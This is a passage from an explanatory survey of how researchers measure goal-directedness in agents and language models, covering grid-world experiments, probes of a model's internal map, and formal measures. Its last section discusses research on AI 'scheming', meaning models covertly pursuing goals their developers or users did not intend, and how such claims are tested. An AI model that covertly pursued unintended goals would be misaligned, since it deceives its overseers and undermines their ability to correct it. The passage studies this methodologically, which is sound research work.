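Experiments can narrow the choice considerably if the observer makes strong assumptions. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list what this requires. The agent must see everything relevant and always do what is best for its goal, including in each new environment. These assumptions exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that always does its worst. If rewards depend only on which state the agent is in, the observer then cannot tell whether they have all been multiplied or had a constant added, but this is harmless. If rewards can also depend on how the agent moves between states, the observer cannot rule out potential shaping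 either.

Skalse and colleagues found that most types of data they examined leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so combining them may not help much. They therefore suggest collecting data from several environments. Amin and Singh's result and the example of the cups both support this advice.

According to Arghal and colleagues, Alexis Bellot and others proved limits in 2025 on what an observer can learn about an agent's goals when the agent's internal model of the world is wrong, or when conditions differ from those in which the observer watched it. In the example of the cups, an agent that steps right might want the blue cup and wrongly believe that it is on the right. An observer who moves the cup learns nothing about what such an agent wants if the agent does not notice the change.

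Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model made by OpenAI, move through a grid of squares towards a goal square, one step at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. But its behaviour could not show whether it treated the key only as a means of opening the door or was also drawn to keys for some other reason, because either would have led it to the key.

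The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67 per cent of its attempts. An agent that used keys only to open doors would have had no reason to prefer that path. The changed grids therefore gave evidence of an attraction to the key itself, which could not be detected when the model needed the key to open the door.

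Fetching the key does not show that the model wants keys. Its instructions explained what keys and doors were, so it may have wrongly expected to need the key. If the model ignored the key after being told plainly that there was no door, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation. If it still went for the key, the observer would have more reason to think that something about the key itself attracted it, although the model might also have failed to use what it was told.

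## Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems, 2018–2026

Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that the agent has a goal. Since 2018, AI researchers have also tried to measure to what extent a system is pursuing a goal at all. Several started from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and tried to quantify how much it helps.

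### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that gives its output for each input, while an "agent" does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer first treats the two as equally likely, then works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour and applies Bayes's rule.

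They tried this on a triangle that moved round a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device's rule could use only the kind of square in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. This gave 24 possible situations with four moves in each, or about 280 trillion possible rules. The agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table shows how badly each explanation predicted the triangle's moves, so lower numbers are better. A difference of one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring explanation by about 2.7.

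| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned when it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run favours the agent over a device that reacts only to the next square by more than 900 to one. The slow route also favours the agent, despite 30 wasted steps, because such a device would have had great difficulty reaching that balloon.

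These verdicts depend on which kinds of device and agent the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation scored 64.5 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent explanation's score improved to 30.3, better than the device's.

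Widening the category of devices causes a deeper problem. If a device may follow any computer program, it may follow one that plans routes to a balloon, so the device explanation can never be much worse than the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising programs that take a long time to run. Whether a system counts as an agent would then depend partly on how much computing the observer allows a device to do.

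### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. They proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Wright had similarly required that a behaviour happen because of what it tends to bring about, but he looked for this in the behaviour's history, while Kenton and colleagues test for it by experiment.

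In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares in a row. The ground is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3.

An experimenter can change either where the cheese usually is or how the mouse slides on the ice, and repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should start going left. If the cheese stays where it was but the mouse now slides the wrong way three times in four, it should also go left, because it will probably slide right, towards the cheese. Hershberger's chicks faced the second kind of problem when they could reach their food only by backing away from it. They kept running towards the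 food, so their running fails the test.

A thermostat also fails, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the finished policy does not adapt, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different one. Jonas had also traced the torpedo's purpose to its makers, though his reason was that the torpedo has no needs.

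As with the devaluation test, the system must detect the change. A mouse that has not noticed the new ice will fail even if it wants the cheese.

### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found another problem with this test. It requires a causal diagram in which someone has already marked certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" that determine how other variables behave. A diagram of the same mouse can include or omit these variables, and the test finds an agent only if they are included. MacDermott and colleagues also wanted to measure degrees of goal-directedness, since the test gives only a yes or no.

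Their measure scores how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. Suppose that cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a mouse, and that the mouse goes to the correct side 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Imagine a range of mice that pursue this utility with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, these are the mice in the noisy rationality model, with every possible value of *β*.
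3. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. It also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its *β* is about 0.69.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the real mouse's choices, and subtract the same average for a coin toss.

For the imaginary mouse, the average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For the coin it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the real mouse always goes to the cheese, the best imaginary mouse predicts every choice with certainty, so its average is zero and the score rises to 0.69.

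The score measures how much evidence each choice gives that the mouse is seeking cheese rather than tossing a coin. At 0.19 nats, each choice multiplies the odds of cheese-seeking by about 1.2 on average, so ten choices multiply them by about seven. If the mouse never misses, each choice doubles the odds, and ten choices multiply them by 1,024.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse's score a minus sign, but they leave it out for simplicity. A high score therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's choices, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

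They also calculated scores for a program that has to reach a goal in a small grid called CliffWorld, where wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies succeed when the goal is bigger, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the program, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the reward it had been maximising.

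The measure also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that can affect a later result only through an earlier one scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square scores at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues were troubled by this trivial goal, and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by defining goals only in terms of results, such as positions on the grid. They add that there would be little point in scoring a language model by the text it produces. If observers leave out the variable that a system's goal depends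 on, they may get a low score for a strongly goal-directed system.

### Willingness and ability

The mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may not want it much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

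(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A model scores one half if its towers average 16 centimetres, when random towers average 15 and the model would average 17 using its full ability. A model that is bad at building towers can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

They estimated a model's full ability by testing it on parts of a task. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The other three tasks involved building two towers as equal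 in height as possible:

- The model knew the heights and only had to say how it would divide the blocks.
- It also had to build the towers, although a fifth of its actions came out at random and a fifth of the replies it received included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- It had to do all this after measuring the blocks for itself.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and got readings as high as 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but did not, and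 it built towers less equal in height than they could have been.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. When dividing known blocks and building the towers, both came close to full goal-directedness, although neither did the task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than other models when they also had to plan them, so their scores were lower. The models ranked much the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer did not matter, but encouragement did not bring it close to the result it could have achieved.

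The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model were equally careless on both, the method would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also note that they measured only how well models pursued the goal they were given. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, for instance, and a model that stops measuring early could be favouring brevity over accuracy. A low score could therefore reflect either a competing goal or weak motivation.

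As a check, the researchers counted how many measurements each model took when it could stop at any time. Psychologists use similar tests to measure persistence in people. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, so their high counts could be mistaken for great persistence.

### Comparing behaviour with a decoded map

A model can also make a wrong move because it represents the locations of objects incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues, whose language model had picked up useless keys, looked for such errors inside the model. They first tested its behaviour in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It made more wrong moves in grids that were larger or had more walls. It did just as well when they rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal, so its route-finding did not depend on one familiar layout.

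They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were right about 70 per cent of the time. The probes often spread the model's own position and the goal across several neighbouring squares, but their top prediction was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. The researchers treated the probes' predictions as a map of what the model believed about the grid, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

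The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. With only four possible moves, a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right by chance, so the 58 per cent needs comparing with the result for maps decoded from other grids. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less accurately overall than the real grid did, at about 82 against 87 per cent. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate positions raised the score, but it would do so somewhat for any map, because more moves then count as correct.

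A probe can also find information that the model does not use. To check, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the goal or the model. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once and at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. They say it is still an open question whether the decoded map causes the behaviour.

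### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behavioural scores nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone chose to describe it.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Since every route is equally useless, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, and they conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But the definition gives this mouse a score of zero, because when nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, the only imaginary mouse to compare it with is one that moves at random. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a note but reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that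 grid, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem for the definition, because a score of zero only means that there is no evidence of goal-directedness.

The absent cheese reveals a different fault. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero for cheese, although it is plainly looking for some. Scheffler's example of a cat at an empty mousehole raised the same problem for earlier definitions. An observer could give the mouse a positive score for visiting places where cheese might be, but would have to think of that goal first. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score when there is no cheese, because the random, actual and best possible results are all the same, which leaves zero divided by zero.

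Rajcic and Søgaard's next objection concerns how specifically a goal is described. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or be willing to wait. Experiments can separate some of these possibilities. The rats that had eaten their fill of one food pressed less for it than for another, so they were not simply after food in general. But nobody can test every finer description of a goal. The CliffWorld scores show that the choice of description matters in practice, since the same policy scored 18.9 for the four-square goal and 35.4 for the narrower one that the search had found.

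A score is therefore meaningful only once someone specifies the goal, the variables and the environment. This does not make it subjective, because people who specify the same things get the same score. A train's speed likewise differs when measured from the platform and from another train, but everyone on the platform gets the same answer. The need to choose a specification is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single number for how goal-directed a system is, because none of these measures includes a rule for making that choice.

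They also consider two mice that can each smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and that move at the same moment. Each decision then depends on the other, so the arrows in the causal diagram form a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' method does not allow. Game theorists can analyse such cases, but they have to assume from the start that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation quickly becomes too long as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits the method's use on AI agents that deal with people and with one another. The mice may still be goal-directed, and an experimenter could partly get round the problem by making one mouse follow a fixed rule and measuring the other.

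Looking inside a system raises similar problems. Two systems may pursue cheese through entirely different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. If a mouse that lives on cheese has learned to look for something yellow, a probe might detect "yellow" but not cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the networks' weights (the numbers fixed by training) which task each had learned. They report doing no better than chance.

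That experiment shows that a goal can be hard to read from a network's weights. It is weaker evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read the changing activity of a single model and could locate the goal approximately. An experimenter can solve the yellow cheese problem by putting something yellow in one place and the cheese in another, much as Loeb separated his caterpillars' food from the light.

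### Recovering a world model from behaviour

An observer can sometimes learn what a system knows from its behaviour, without using a probe. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. They also proved that an observer can recover these predictions from the agent's policy.

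In a simplified example, pressing a lever turns on a light with a probability that the observer does not know. The observer asks the agent to make the light come on either at most *k* times in 100 presses or more than *k* times, and the agent indicates its choice by its first move. To have the best chance of success, the agent should choose whichever outcome is more likely. If the probability is 0.7, it should choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 69 or less and "at most *k*" when *k* is 70 or more. The observer raises *k* until the agent's choice changes, which shows that the agent's policy reflects a probability of about 0.7. The same procedure works for every action in every situation, and the estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

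The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. The agent must accept long, complicated goals as instructions and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. The result does not hold for agents that are good only at goals they can reach in a single step.

The result also concerns what information a system contains, not how the system stores it. A vast lookup table that gave the correct action for every goal would contain the same predictions, spread over its entries, so the theorem does not settle the dispute over Block's machine. It also does not help an observer discover a system's goals, since the observer supplies them.

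### Ape language and AI scheming

Some researchers have gone further and attributed to language models goals that nobody gave them. They study whether models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals that their developers or users did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues compared this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argued that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in their animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

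The best-known anecdote is about the chimpanzee Washoe, who signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. A single occasion isn't enough to tell whether she invented a name for the swan or named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to use signs, changed his mind about apes' signing after video recordings showed that Nim's teachers had often prompted him and that many of his signs copied theirs.

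The comparison is a fair warning about method, but language models, unlike Washoe, often write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have used these records to argue that a model had formed a goal of its own. Rajcic and Søgaard object that reading such records by hand is highly subjective, and that it is uncertain whether models would behave the same way in ordinary use as in a staged test. Written reasoning is also itself behaviour, and it does not always predict what a model will do next. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure the blocks again and then did not. A researcher who suspects a hidden goal can treat what the model writes as a hypothesis about that goal, then test it by changing the situation so that the goal would call for a different action.
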